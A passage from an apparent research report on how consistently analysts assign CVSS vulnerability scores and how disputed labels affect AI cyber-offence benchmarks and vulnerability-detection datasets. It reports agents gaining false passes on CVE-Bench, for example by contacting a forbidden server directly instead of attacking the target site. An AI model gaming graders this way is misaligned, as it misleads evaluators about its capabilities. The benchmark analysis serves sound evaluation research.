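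People agreed with their own earlier band 57% of the time, while two different participants in the main survey agreed on the band for the same four vulnerabilities 42% of the time. The small gap suggests that much of the disagreement between analysts does not come from settled differences of opinion. A company that relied on one analyst would see fewer conflicting scores only because nobody would score the same flaw twice.

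The follow-up probably overstates how inconsistent scoring is in everyday work. Wunder and colleagues chose the stored cross-site scripting and Acrobat flaws for it because participants had scored them less consistently than similar ones. The other two vulnerabilities were security deficiencies, which some participants thought CVSS should not cover. Some people may have learned more about CVSS before the follow-up and changed their answers for good reasons.

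If the changes are mostly random, combining several people's scores should cancel some of them out. But it would not correct errors that most people share. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong Scope for both cross-site scripting flaws.

### What education and experience change

*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) tested whether security knowledge makes people better at scoring vulnerabilities. The participants were 35 computer science master's students with no security training, 19 master's students specialising in security, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience but no security degree. None had used CVSS version 3 to score vulnerabilities before.

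All three groups attended the same introductory seminar. They then had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities, using only the CVE descriptions and a summary of the scoring rules. The researchers used the scores of the group that maintains CVSS as the reference labels. They left out Scope because even its designers were debating how to identify the right value.

*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives the average size of the errors. An error of one step means choosing the neighbouring option, such as Low instead of None.

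| Metric | Computer science students | Security students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Attack Complexity | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| User Interaction | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Privileges Required | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Confidentiality | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Integrity | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Availability | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Attack Complexity and User Interaction each have only two options, so their average error is also the share of wrong answers. The computer science students got 45% to 47% wrong, barely better than guessing. The professionals got 35% and 28% wrong.

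Security education helped most with the three impact metrics, where it cut the odds of an error by more than half. Professional experience had a similar effect on those metrics, but the professionals clearly outperformed the security students only on User Interaction. Among the professionals, each additional year of experience cut the odds of an error by 14% on User Interaction and 20% on Privileges Required. Professionals who knew more about attack techniques had less than half the odds of an error on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity. The results for years of experience and knowledge of attack techniques are tentative because only 13 professionals filled in the background questionnaire.

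Wunder and colleagues, by contrast, found that years of using CVSS, attending FIRST's training courses and claiming to know the documentation made no difference to performance. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, as did those who answered more questions about its rules correctly. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in performance.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Allodi and colleagues compared beginners in CVSS version 3 who had very different backgrounds, and graded up to 210 ratings per person. The people in the later survey all used CVSS already, and with only five graded ratings each, the survey could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience. General security knowledge probably helps people who are new to scoring, while years of practice do little to teach people rules they never look up.

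Many participants did not know those rules. In one survey question, participants rated Privileges Required for a flaw that lets an ordinary user do moderate damage and an administrator do serious damage. The documented answer is High, which 29 of 196 chose. Another 74 chose Low and 36 chose None.

*Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) gave some of its 389 participants, recruited online, a tool that highlights relevant keywords in the description. The tool did not consistently improve accuracy across levels of expertise, though it helped with Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and Scope. Participants also improved on later tasks, so the researchers suggest using the tool for training.

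### When experts compare finished vectors

In the study by Mell and colleagues, 12 CVSS maintainers compared the severity of 66 vectors, which are finished sets of ratings. The study tested only how the maintainers judged the severity of those ratings, because they had no descriptions to interpret.

Each expert compared two vectors at a time and said which was more severe and whether the difference was large. The experts were asked for their own opinions, not the official scores. On average, two experts differed on 22.5% of the vector pairs. In 14.4% of pairs, each considered a different vector worse, and in the rest of the disagreements, only one of them called the two equal. Random orderings would conflict about half the time, so the experts agreed fairly well. Many comparisons must have been easy, though, because one vector was at least as severe as the other on every metric.

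Even these experts were not fully consistent with themselves. One expert, whose answers stood out from the others', repeated the whole exercise and gave different answers on 27.9% of pairs. Another had entered every answer backwards. The researchers noticed because that person's answers conflicted with everyone else's on 82% of pairs. After they reversed the answers, the figure fell to 26%.

In an earlier trial of the method, three computer security researchers who were not experienced vulnerability analysts compared 65 vectors. Mell's *The Generation of Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021) reports "general agreement", with opposite orderings in about 9% of comparisons. Specialist experience may not matter much once somebody has settled the ratings.

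Merging the maintainers' opinions cancelled out many individual differences. The formula and the merged opinion put 65 of the 66 vectors in the same severity band, and their agreement generally improved as the researchers included more experts. These results don't show that two analysts would choose the same vector from the same description, and the participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey disagreed on that choice.

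### Is agreement high or low?

Miranda, Coutinho and colleagues (2025) read this literature much more favourably. In *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches*, they describe agreement among experts and non-experts on CVSS scores as "typically high". They also report that NVD and CNA vectors differed in more than half of the records in every year from 2015 to 2024, including 10,001 of 13,982 records for 2023. They attribute much of this disagreement to context, since a vendor may know how its product uses a vulnerable component when the NVD does not.

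On that view, people mostly agree when they have the same information. Miranda and colleagues cite the experiment by Allodi and colleagues in support, but Allodi and colleagues drew conclusions from it both for and against this view. They described participants' severity scores as "only marginally off" from the reference in 2018, but wrote in 2020 that "assessment variability could be high".

Both descriptions are defensible. Participants chose the wrong option in roughly 30% to 60% of cases, depending on the group and the metric. That is a lot if each rating has to be right, but most errors were off by only one step, and errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out in the final score. The Open edX figures can also be read either way, since pairs agreed on the exact band 37% of the time but were within one band 80% of the time.

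The choice of statistic can reverse a comparison. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which gives credit for near misses. For Attack Vector, they classed agreement as poor for the Chrome flaw (0.33) and moderate for the banking app (0.75). Yet a pair of participants was more likely to give exactly the same answer for Chrome (58%) than for the app (53%). The app's coefficient is higher because people who disagreed about it mostly chose Network or Adjacent, which are neighbouring options, while those who disagreed about Chrome chose Network or Local, which are two steps apart.

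Analysts also tend to agree with a reference label more often than with each other, because two people who both get the label wrong can choose different wrong answers. Across the eight vulnerabilities in the survey, participants' severity bands matched the reference 55% of the time, while pairs of participants matched each other 41% of the time.

Agreement also depends on the raters and the items. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight raters from universities and industry assessed threats using the CVSS version 4.0 metrics and ten further factors. Two raters' scores fell in the same severity band 92% of the time. These raters had first worked through two calibration examples and were judging threats to a single protocol, whereas Wunder and colleagues gave participants no shared practice and chose flaws known to divide them. The 92%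 figure is also not corrected for chance agreement.

Which agreement figure matters depends on how the score will be used. Allodi and colleagues mention a rule that merchants who accept payment cards must have no vulnerabilities scoring above 4. With that cut-off, two participants in the Open edX case would reach the same decision 88% of the time, because nearly everyone scored the flaw medium or higher. They would agree 80% of the time with a cut-off at 9.0, but only 50% of the time with one at 7.0, which runs through the middle of the participants' scores.

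## Why analysts disagree

Analysts may disagree because one of them made a mistake or knows something the other doesn't, or because they interpret the scoring rules differently or have different installations of the software in mind. The cause matters to anyone using the labels because a mistake makes one of the two labels wrong, while analysts thinking of different installations can both be right.

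### Eight causes

To find out why scores differ, Zhang and colleagues contacted the NVD and six CNAs. They chose CNAs that had joined discussions in the group that maintains CVSS, or whose scores differed a lot from the NVD's. They sent each CNA slides and a file of its own records, and asked for possible reasons. They grouped the answers into eight root causes and presented them at a meeting of the CVSS group, where seven more experts commented. The last column of the table below puts these causes into broader categories.

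| Root cause | What it means | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence is not an error | The flaw is more dangerous in some products or set-ups than in others | Legitimate difference |
| Different weakness types or products | Records with the same description concern different flaws | Legitimate difference |
| Selective disclosure of reasoning | The CNA publishes reasons for only some of its ratings | Missing information |
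| Human error | Somebody submitted wrong or incomplete data | Error |
| Too little detail | The description doesn't support a particular rating | Missing information |
| Unequal information | The CNA has internal knowledge that the NVD lacks | Missing information |
| Different risk models | Analysts score different attack scenarios | Ambiguous rules or legitimate difference |
| Ambiguity in CVSS | The specification allows more than one reading | Ambiguous rules |

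Zhang and colleagues illustrate the causes with 12 vulnerabilities, 11 of which involve missing information. They picked these examples to illustrate their list, so the proportion doesn't show how often missing information causes disagreement. Their email asking for feedback had also already remarked that "short texts don't help", which may have influenced the replies. And the CNAs were explaining their own scores, so they had little reason to admit carelessness. One CNA suggested relying on CNAs' scores because the NVD handles too many records to check each one in depth.

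Self-interest is missing from the list, perhaps for the same reason. One participant in the survey by Wunder and colleagues admitted to choosing Physical for Attack Vector "arbitrarily" to force a low score. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, VulDB's guide to its scoring, accuses vendors of adjusting vectors to reach the severity they want. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that people who report flaws to bug bounty firms may play up the impact to improve their chances of a reward.

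### Missing facts and unclear rules

People often make mistakes before scoring begins, as with the wrong descriptions of the HPE Data Protector flaws. Missing information is harder to spot. Some CNAs publish explanations of their ratings, but usually only for unusual ones, such as a High for Attack Complexity. An outsider who finds no explanation has to guess that the rating was Low.

Participants' comments in Wunder and colleagues' survey help distinguish disagreements caused by missing facts from those caused by unclear rules. Participants complained of too little context 67 times for the three impact metrics, 18 times for Attack Complexity and 16 times for Privileges Required, but only 9 times for Scope, 8 times for Attack Vector and 3 times for User Interaction. Yet Scope was the metric on which their answers barely depended on which vulnerability they were rating. One participant compared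 asking ten people about Scope to getting "10 coin tosses". Participants' difficulty with Scope was with the rule itself, so more detail about each vulnerability would probably not have helped much.

Over 30% of the participants had never consulted the documentation, and consulting it doesn't always settle the matter. In its examples, FIRST recommends Local as the Attack Vector for a malicious PDF if the flaw is in document software and opening the file triggers it, but Network if the victim could load the file either over a network or from a local disk. Its user guide adds that Local is right when one program receives the file and passes it to another. An analyst could use this advice to defend either answer for a PDF that arrives by email.

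CVSS version 4 is meant to remove some of the ambiguity, for example by splitting Attack Complexity into two metrics. The CVSS group also spent several meetings clarifying what counts as user interaction.

Analysts can agree even when the description is inadequate. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts at a CNA to score Dirty Pipe, a Linux flaw that they had exploited in tests. The analysts' vector matched those from the NVD, the Linux company SUSE and CISA on all eight metrics. But the analysts said the description gave too little information to rate Attack Complexity and left User Interaction unclear. The other scorers may have known about the flaw from elsewhere, or happened to fill the gaps in the same way.

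### The runC flaw

The same two analysts had also carried out an attack on runC, a program that starts containers, the walled-off compartments in which many servers run their applications. The flaw, CVE-2019-5736, lets a malicious container take control of the machine that hosts it. Zhang and colleagues compared the analysts' vector with four published ones. All five have the same ratings for six metrics: Local for Attack Vector, Required for User Interaction, Changed for Scope, and High for all three kinds of impact. They differ on the other two:

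| Source | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| NVD | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Analysts who carried out the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

The split over Attack Complexity has at least three possible explanations. One, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that the vulnerability descriptions differ. SUSE and Red Hat use the same description, which the analysts found had too little detail to support a rating, while the NVD and Canonical share a slightly more detailed one.

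Analysts may also have been scoring software that was set up differently. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-5736* notes that SELinux, a Linux security feature, mitigates the flaw when set to enforce its rules. One Red Hat product isn't affected because it keeps the vulnerable file on read-only storage. Red Hat argues that scores for open-source components depend on how each vendor builds them, so its own scores may legitimately differ from the NVD's. The two analysts worked on Ubuntu, Canonical's version of Linux, and agreed with Canonical.

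The third possible explanation is that the sources used different versions of CVSS. SUSE's vector and the one on Red Hat's own page use version 3.0, while the other three use 3.1. The *User Guide* for version 3.1 adds that analysts should assume the attacker already knows the target's general configuration and default defences. That makes a Low rating easier to justify, although an attacker who knows about a defence may still have to get past it. All three explanations divide the sources in the same way, so this case alone can't show which is right.

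The disagreement over Privileges Required seems to have a different cause. The analysts chose High because the attacker needs root access, the most powerful kind, inside the container. The public description includes the same requirement, as reproduced in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database (INCIBE, *CVE-2019-5736*, 2019). But the NVD chose None, probably because somebody with full control of a container may have no account on the machine outside it. The answer is High if the question is about access to the container and None if it is about access to the machine, and more facts about the flaw wouldn't settle which question to ask.

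Red Hat and the two analysts differed on both disputed metrics but reached the same score, 7.7. All five scores are in the high band.

### Two attack paths in one record

CVE-2024-20509 affects Cisco devices that give employees remote access to a company network. According to the NVD's *CVE-2024-20509 Detail*, an attacker could take over a user's connection or prevent the user from connecting. Zhang and colleagues explain that the record covers two attack paths. One depends on timing, which calls for a High Attack Complexity rating, and the other is simpler and affects only availability.

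A CVSS vector has room for only one rating per metric, so an analyst has to pick a path or blend the two. The CNA told the researchers that it scored the scenario with the highest impact. Other organisations may combine everything in the description, even when the details belong to separate attacks. The published vectors differ on three metrics:

| Source | Attack Complexity | Scope | Availability | Score |
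|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | High | Unchanged | High | 5.9 |
| Cisco | Low | Changed | Low | 5.8 |

The NVD considered the attack both harder to carry out and more damaging than Cisco did, and the scores are almost identical only because these differences cancel out. Both could have reached their ratings while understanding the flaw correctly.

### Assuming the worst

Analysts also need a way to rate a flaw when facts are missing. The NVD's policy, set out in *Vulnerability Metrics*, is to assume the worst case. If a vendor announces a flaw without giving any details, the NVD scores it 10.0.

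Under CVSS, analysts should assume a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst realistic effect of a known flaw across the places where the software runs. The NVD's policy also extends the worst-case assumption to facts about the flaw that nobody has published.

Assuming the worst when a description leaves something out pushes scores systematically upward. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 flaws resemble the Webmin one, with the same ratings on every metric except perhaps Privileges Required, and that none of the descriptions mentions a login. Fifty of the flaws need no login and deserve a 9.8, 30 need an ordinary account and deserve an 8.8, and 20 need an administrator's account and deserve a 7.2. The correct average is 9.0. An analyst who assumes the worst gives all 100 flaws a 9.8, which is 0.8 points too high on average and never too low. An analyst who guessed would score some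 flaws too high and others too low.

There is a reasonable case for the policy, since missing details may hide something serious and a vendor can't get a lower score by withholding them. But it annoys maintainers who know their flaws are minor. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. Stenberg (2023), in *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels*, complains that the NVD rates almost all the curl flaws it scores as worse than curl's own team does. The team rated one flaw medium, partly because an attacker would have only a very short time to exploit it, but the NVD gave it 9.8.

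The dispute over another curl flaw, CVE-2023-27536, had several causes. As Stenberg recounts in *NVD damage continued* (2023), curl's team rated it low and the NVD rated it 9.8. After he complained, the NVD lowered its score to 7.2. He then argued that Attack Complexity and Privileges Required should both be High, which would have lowered the score to 4.4. The NVD accepted one change, which brought the score to 5.9, and asked for public evidence before it would make the other. Stenberg's proposed vector also scores 5.9 if Privileges Required is None, so the change the NVD withheld was probably the one to Privileges Required. He replied that the source code was public and that anyone could check his claims by running it.

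Most of the drop in the score, from 9.8 to 5.9, thus followed objections from somebody who knew the code. The further drop to 4.4 depended on what the NVD would accept as evidence. A score of 4.4 is still medium, though, and curl's team had rated the flaw low. The team abandoned CVSS years ago and also considers how common the affected configuration is, which the CVSS base score leaves out. More evidence about the flaw would not close this gap, because the two scales measure different things.

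Stenberg was writing about cases that had angered him, so they don't show how often the NVD overrates flaws. Insiders can also underrate them. A commenter on his post reminded him of his 2016 post about a flaw that Red Hat's security team had rated moderate. The flaw involved a single misplaced byte, but it turned out to let an attacker run code with full control of the system.

Outside scorers other than the NVD also give high scores. heise online's *Vulnerability assessment* reports that CISA gave a 9.1 to a flaw that the curl project had rated low. In *CVSS is dead to us*, Stenberg (2025) blames outside scorers' lack of time and lack of knowledge about the software.

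In April 2026, NIST stopped routinely rescoring vulnerabilities that already have a CNA score. The worst-case policy has affected fewer new records since then, but it still matters to anyone who uses older ones.

### Which CNAs differ from the NVD

Zhang and colleagues used regressions to test which features of a CNA or a record are associated with disagreement. The first, a logistic regression on 43,997 records, estimates how each feature changes the odds that the CNA's vector differs from the NVD's.

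Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a CNA differs from the NVD on half its records, the odds of a difference are 1. An odds ratio of 9.8 would raise those odds to 9.8, so the CNA would differ on 91% of records, which is less than twice as often, not 9.8 times as often. An odds ratio of 1.9 would mean differing on 66%.

The researchers report that the odds of disagreement are 9.8 times as high for CNAs that are security researchers, 1.9 times as high for vendors and 1.8 times as high for computer emergency response teams (CERTs), each compared with other types. They also report that the odds are about eight times higher when the CNA publishes its score before the NVD does.

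These figures are easy to misread, because the model lets the effect of scoring first vary by type of CNA. The 9.8 and 1.9 apply only when the NVD scored first, and the eightfold increase applies in full only to a CNA that belongs to none of the listed types. Combining the published coefficients gives a fuller picture. (The table omits bug bounty firms, of which there are only four.)

| Type of CNA | Odds ratio against other types, NVD first | Odds ratio against other types, CNA first | Increase in odds when the CNA scores first |
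|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 9.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 times |
| Vendor | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.7 times |
| CERT | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.2 times |
| Open source | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9.8 times |
| Hosted service | 0.2 | 0.3 | 11.6 times |

Vendors' scores are more likely than other CNAs' scores to differ from the NVD's when the NVD scored first, but less likely when the CNA scored first. In the second case, the NVD's analysts may trust vendors to know their own products, or may be persuaded by the reasoning that vendors publish.

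The regression can't show that either explanation is right, or even that a CNA's type causes disagreement. Different types of CNA handle different software and flaws, and the model doesn't control for the kind of flaw, the year or the individual CNA. One large organisation with unusual habits could therefore account for much of the result for its type. VulDB is an obvious candidate, because it publishes flaws in other companies' products and so probably counts as a researcher. For some Microsoft flaws, it deliberately rates all three impacts Low where Microsoft rates them High, which would lower a score of 9.8 to 7.3. It makes an exception if Microsoft's wording implies full control of the system regardless of which user is logged in.

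The effect of scoring order is just as hard to interpret, because a CNA that publishes after the NVD may have copied the NVD's vector. Copying would make disagreement rarer when the NVD scores first, even if the order had no influence on anyone's judgement.

The model also leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Its pseudo-R² is 0.117, where 0 means the features add nothing to the prediction and 1 means the prediction is perfect. Missing or mismatched weakness types raise the odds of disagreement by about 17%. Each extra word in the description lowers them by 0.2%, so 50 more words would lower them by about 10%. This modestly supports the idea that fuller descriptions help, but word count is a poor measure of whether a description contains the facts an analyst needs.

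A second regression, on the 26,931 records with conflicting scores, estimates the direction of the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vendors and CERTs tend to score flaws about 1.2 points higher than the NVD, and researchers about 1.1 points lower. But those coefficients are adjustments to a baseline in which the CNA's score is already 1.5 points below the NVD's. Adding 1.2 still leaves a vendor about 0.3 points below the NVD, before a small correction for the length of the description. Researchers score 2.6 points below the NVD when the NVD scored first, and 1.8 points below when the researchers scored first.

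The researchers criticise an earlier study for concluding that the NVD generally scores vulnerabilities higher than CNAs do, yet their own model's results go in the same direction for most vulnerability types. Either worst-case scoring by the NVD or VulDB's policy of rating impacts low would produce that pattern, and the regression can't separate the two explanations.

### Random error, lean and different readings

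Random error is the part of a score that might change if the analyst scored the same vulnerability again on another day. Many scores did change in Wunder and colleagues' follow-up. Averaging several independent scores reduces this error, and would also reduce it when people grade an AI model's answers.

Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias toward scoring too high or too low. Ten analysts who all assume the worst will produce an average as inflated as one analyst's score. Correcting the bias requires a reference that doesn't share it and some idea of when the bias applies. Assuming the worst raises scores only for records with missing details, so subtracting 0.8 points from every NVD score would score well-described flaws too low.

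When analysts read the question differently, collecting more scores only shows how popular each reading is. Zhang and colleagues encountered this when they rebuilt CVSS-BERT, a language model that predicts CVSS ratings from descriptions, and tested it against Wordfence's ratings. Its accuracy on User Interaction was about 40% lower than the published figure. Wordfence and the NVD disagree far more often on that metric than on Privileges Required, so the cause looks much more like a difference in rules than carelessness. Training a model further on one organisation's labels wouldn't teach it the other's rule.

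Red Hat's score of 7.7 for the runC flaw may be right for Red Hat's systems, and the NVD's 8.6 may be right for a machine without the same defences. If so, their average, about 8.2, would be wrong for both. Someone therefore has to decide what the label should measure, or keep both labels and record what each one means.

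## How vulnerability labels enter AI cyber-offence tests

Many tests of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks reuse real vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed, and some take them directly from CVE records. A disputed label can therefore affect a test before any model attempts it.

### From CVE record to test item

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built *CVE-Bench*, a 40-item test, from the NVD. They considered every vulnerability published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, and kept those that had a CVSS score of at least 9.0 and were in free, open-source web applications. They dropped flaws that affect only one platform, such as Windows, and any they couldn't reproduce.

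For each remaining record, they set up the vulnerable application in an isolated environment and carried out an attack themselves to confirm that it worked. Each item took 5 to 24 hours of work. One item, CVE-2024-4223, involves a WordPress plugin for online courses that fails to check users' permissions, so people without an account can change or delete data. The model receives the NVD's description of the flaw in the "one-day" version of the test, but has to find a flaw without a description in the "zero-day" version.

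The model passes if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive. A program running alongside the application checks for each outcome.

The severity score is used only to select flaws for the test, but many of the 40 selected were close to being excluded. The critical band starts at 9.0, and thirteen score 9.0 or 9.1. Another 21 score 9.8, and with the usual vector for that score, changing either Privileges Required to Low or User Interaction to Required lowers it to 8.8. The Webmin flaw would have met the severity requirement with NIST's score of 9.8 but not with Baines's 7.2.

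The researchers don't state whose score they used when both a CNA and the NVD had published one. Eleven of the items involve WordPress or its plugins. Wordfence, which scores many WordPress flaws, often disagrees with the NVD about User Interaction, so the choice of source could easily change which flaws qualify.

Selecting flaws by a severity cut-off also tends to include overrated ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 web flaws are truly critical. Analysts recognise 90 of these, but also rate 5% of the other 900, or 45 flaws, as critical. They have labelled 94.5% of the flaws correctly, yet a third of those rated critical (45 of 135) are overrated. The NVD's policy of assuming the worst would make overrating more likely for flaws with vague descriptions.

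A flaw with an inflated severity rating can still make a good test item, because the test measures whether the model breaks in. But people may overstate the result. Saying that the model "exploited half of the critical vulnerabilities" is wrong if many of them weren't critical.

The model may not use the flaw in the CVE record. In one item, an agent (a model that can use tools and work in steps) broke in through a flaw in the login form that was easier to exploit than the recorded one. Over five attempts, this agent succeeded more often without the NVD's descriptions than with them. The researchers found that, without a description, it could look for easier ways in. An item's severity score and weakness type may therefore describe a flaw that the model did not use.

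### False passes and false failures

An execution check can give a false pass, crediting a model that hasn't done what the item is supposed to test. It can also give a false failure, denying credit to a model that has done it or would have done it if the task had been set up properly.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular tests of AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Seven had faults in how they decided success, and seven had faults in the tasks themselves. In a customer service test called τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. These tasks contained impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and agents passed if they left the database unchanged. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to websites since its release broke 13 of the 46 web browser tasks and made a leading agent's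 score on them 28 percentage points too low.

The researchers also re-examined CVE-Bench and found two sources of false passes. The audit and the CVE-Bench paper have the same first and last authors, so this was partly a self-audit. The check for one type of database attack passed a model if a particular command appeared anywhere in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. The researchers put the resulting overestimate at 32.5 percentage points.

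The other faulty check tested whether a model could make the website contact a forbidden server. Models could pass by contacting that server directly, without attacking the website. The researchers became suspicious when agents passed this check in every trial run, and blocking the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

These figures can't simply be subtracted from the original results. The CVE-Bench paper gives a top success rate of 13% in its abstract, and 25% in its results section for agents that saw the descriptions. The 32.5-point overestimate is larger than either rate, so it must come from different runs.

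*CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on self-improving cybersecurity agents, reports that version 2.0 of CVE-Bench included fixes prompted by the audit. It also lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from February 2026, but that score covers 34 of the 40 items and comes from version 1.0, which predates the fixes. Unless OpenAI had repaired the checks itself, some of that 90% may be false passes. Subtracting both overestimates in full, a crude correction, would still leave about 48%, far above the 2025 results.

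At least the NVD's descriptions can't have distorted OpenAI's score. As the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI gives models neither a description of the flaw nor the source code.

### Tests that start from a crash

Another widely used test, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), avoids most database labels. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects, taken from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source software and records the crashes. Severity scores were not used to select them. Most are memory-handling errors, which automatic tools can detect as the program runs.

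The researchers also didn't need a database's list of affected versions, because OSS-Fuzz keeps the input that caused each crash. They could rerun that input on successive versions of the code to find the change that stopped the crash. A model receives the code from just before that change and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

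The descriptions are the least reliable part. GPT-4.1, a language model, produced them by rephrasing the messages that developers wrote when they fixed the flaws. Half are 24 words or shorter. GPT-4.1 also screened out messages that gave too little information or covered several fixes, and a human check of 300 cases put the screening's precision at 96%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are still too vague, so it treats 95% as the highest achievable score.

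Running both the vulnerable and the fixed version makes it harder for a model to pass by triggering the wrong flaw, but the check only works if the fix is complete. If the fix is partial, a model that reproduces the right flaw will crash both versions and be wrongly marked as failing. Wang, Shi and colleagues investigated 759 cases in which models had crashed a supposedly fixed version. They found 18 incomplete fixes, which were errors in the reference labels, and replaced those versions with later ones that had removed the flaw.

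When CyberGym came out in 2025, the best model without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9% of items. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 83.1%, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by depthfirst, which has its own interest in the rankings.

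Models have little room left to improve on this test. Epoch AI adds that the instructions don't make clear that models must use the described flaw, and that Anthropic's leading models crash the software on at least 95% of items if any flaw counts. In some of the remaining failures, the model may therefore have found a different flaw, which doesn't indicate weaker ability.

### From a crash to a working attack

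Crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a May 2026 Anthropic post by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, discusses two newer tests of the harder skill, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The researchers took them from a public tracker of V8 exploits. Epoch AI describes them as flaws that experts know or strongly suspect an attacker could use to run code. The researchers therefore selected vulnerabilities based on evidence that an attack is possible rather than on severity scores.

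Programs check for 16 separate capabilities, with no human or model judge. For the lower levels, they compare the vulnerable version of the software with the fixed one. For the higher levels, the model's attack has to answer fresh challenges under varied conditions, so a memorised answer fails. Another program scans the transcripts for cheating. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running its own code within V8, on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. No other model reached it with the standard set-up.

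*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of 898 vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Most of the ordinary program flaws come from CyberGym. For some of the others, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the input that triggers the flaw, and people checked that it matched the description. The researchers selected for high severity in only one of their two sources of Linux flaws.

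A model has to retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code without authorisation. A model judge then decides whether it used the flaw in the description. The two requirements give quite different results:

| Model | Secrets captured | Captured using the described flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
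| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |

GPT-5.5 is 7% behind Mythos Preview when all captured secrets count, and 24% behind when the model must also use the described flaw. Wang, Schiller and colleagues use the stricter count because it keeps comparisons between models fair and helps defenders judge how serious a particular flaw is, but they also regard the other captures as important evidence of capability. The count of all captures seems more relevant to a capability threshold, because an attacker can succeed through any flaw.

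ExploitGym probably has many false failures, because nobody has shown that every item is solvable. Its developers confirmed that each flaw can be triggered, but not that an attacker can use it to run code. They told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% of the flaws could be exploited this way with the standard defences switched off, as they were in the main experiment. If 65% are solvable, that leaves about 584 items, and Mythos Preview's success rate rises from 17% to 27%.

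Other failures reflect the test conditions. GPT-5.4 refused 36 items on safety grounds, and Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up after deciding that a flaw wasn't exploitable. When the researchers extended Mythos Preview's time limit from two hours to six, it was still solving new items well after the two-hour mark. The check correctly recorded that no secret was captured in these cases, but the score underestimates what the models could do.

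The May results also understate what current models can do. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 performs modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic reported five tests for Opus 5, including these two but not CyberGym.

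### Systems trained on the labels

Execution checks do not protect a system that learns from the labels themselves. One such system is CVSS-BERT, which Zhang and colleagues rebuilt using the original training method. They removed any training description that also appeared in the test data and measured accuracy separately for each CNA.

The drop was 40% on Wordfence's User Interaction ratings and similarly large on VulDB's records for Privileges Required and the three impact metrics. These are the metrics on which each CNA differs most from the NVD.

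Disagreement between the sources could account for nearly all of the Wordfence drop. Wordfence and the NVD disagree on User Interaction 45% of the time, so a model that had learned the NVD's ratings perfectly would match Wordfence only 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 papers that mention CVSS, published between 2021 and 2025 at seven leading security and software engineering conferences. They judged that using CVSS scores from a different source could substantially change the results of 25 of them. Ten of the 25 used the scores as an input or to filter vulnerabilities, as CVE-Bench does, and seven used them as the correct answers in an evaluation.

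Datasets for training programs to spot vulnerable code had even worse label problems. Researchers typically built them by following a CVE record to the code change that fixed the flaw, then labelling every function in that change as vulnerable. But developers often tidy up unrelated code in the same change. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found that 20% to 71% of vulnerability labels in the real-world datasets they examined were inaccurate. Between 17% and 99% of the entries were duplicates, which let a model score well by remembering training examples.

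Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset, in 2024. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the only function the fix changed or if the NVD's description pointed to it. One model's F1 score, which combines how many flaws it finds with how many of its warnings are right, was 68% on an older dataset and 3% on PrimeVul. Wrong labels don't explain the whole difference, because they also removed duplicates and tested models on newer code than the models had trained on.

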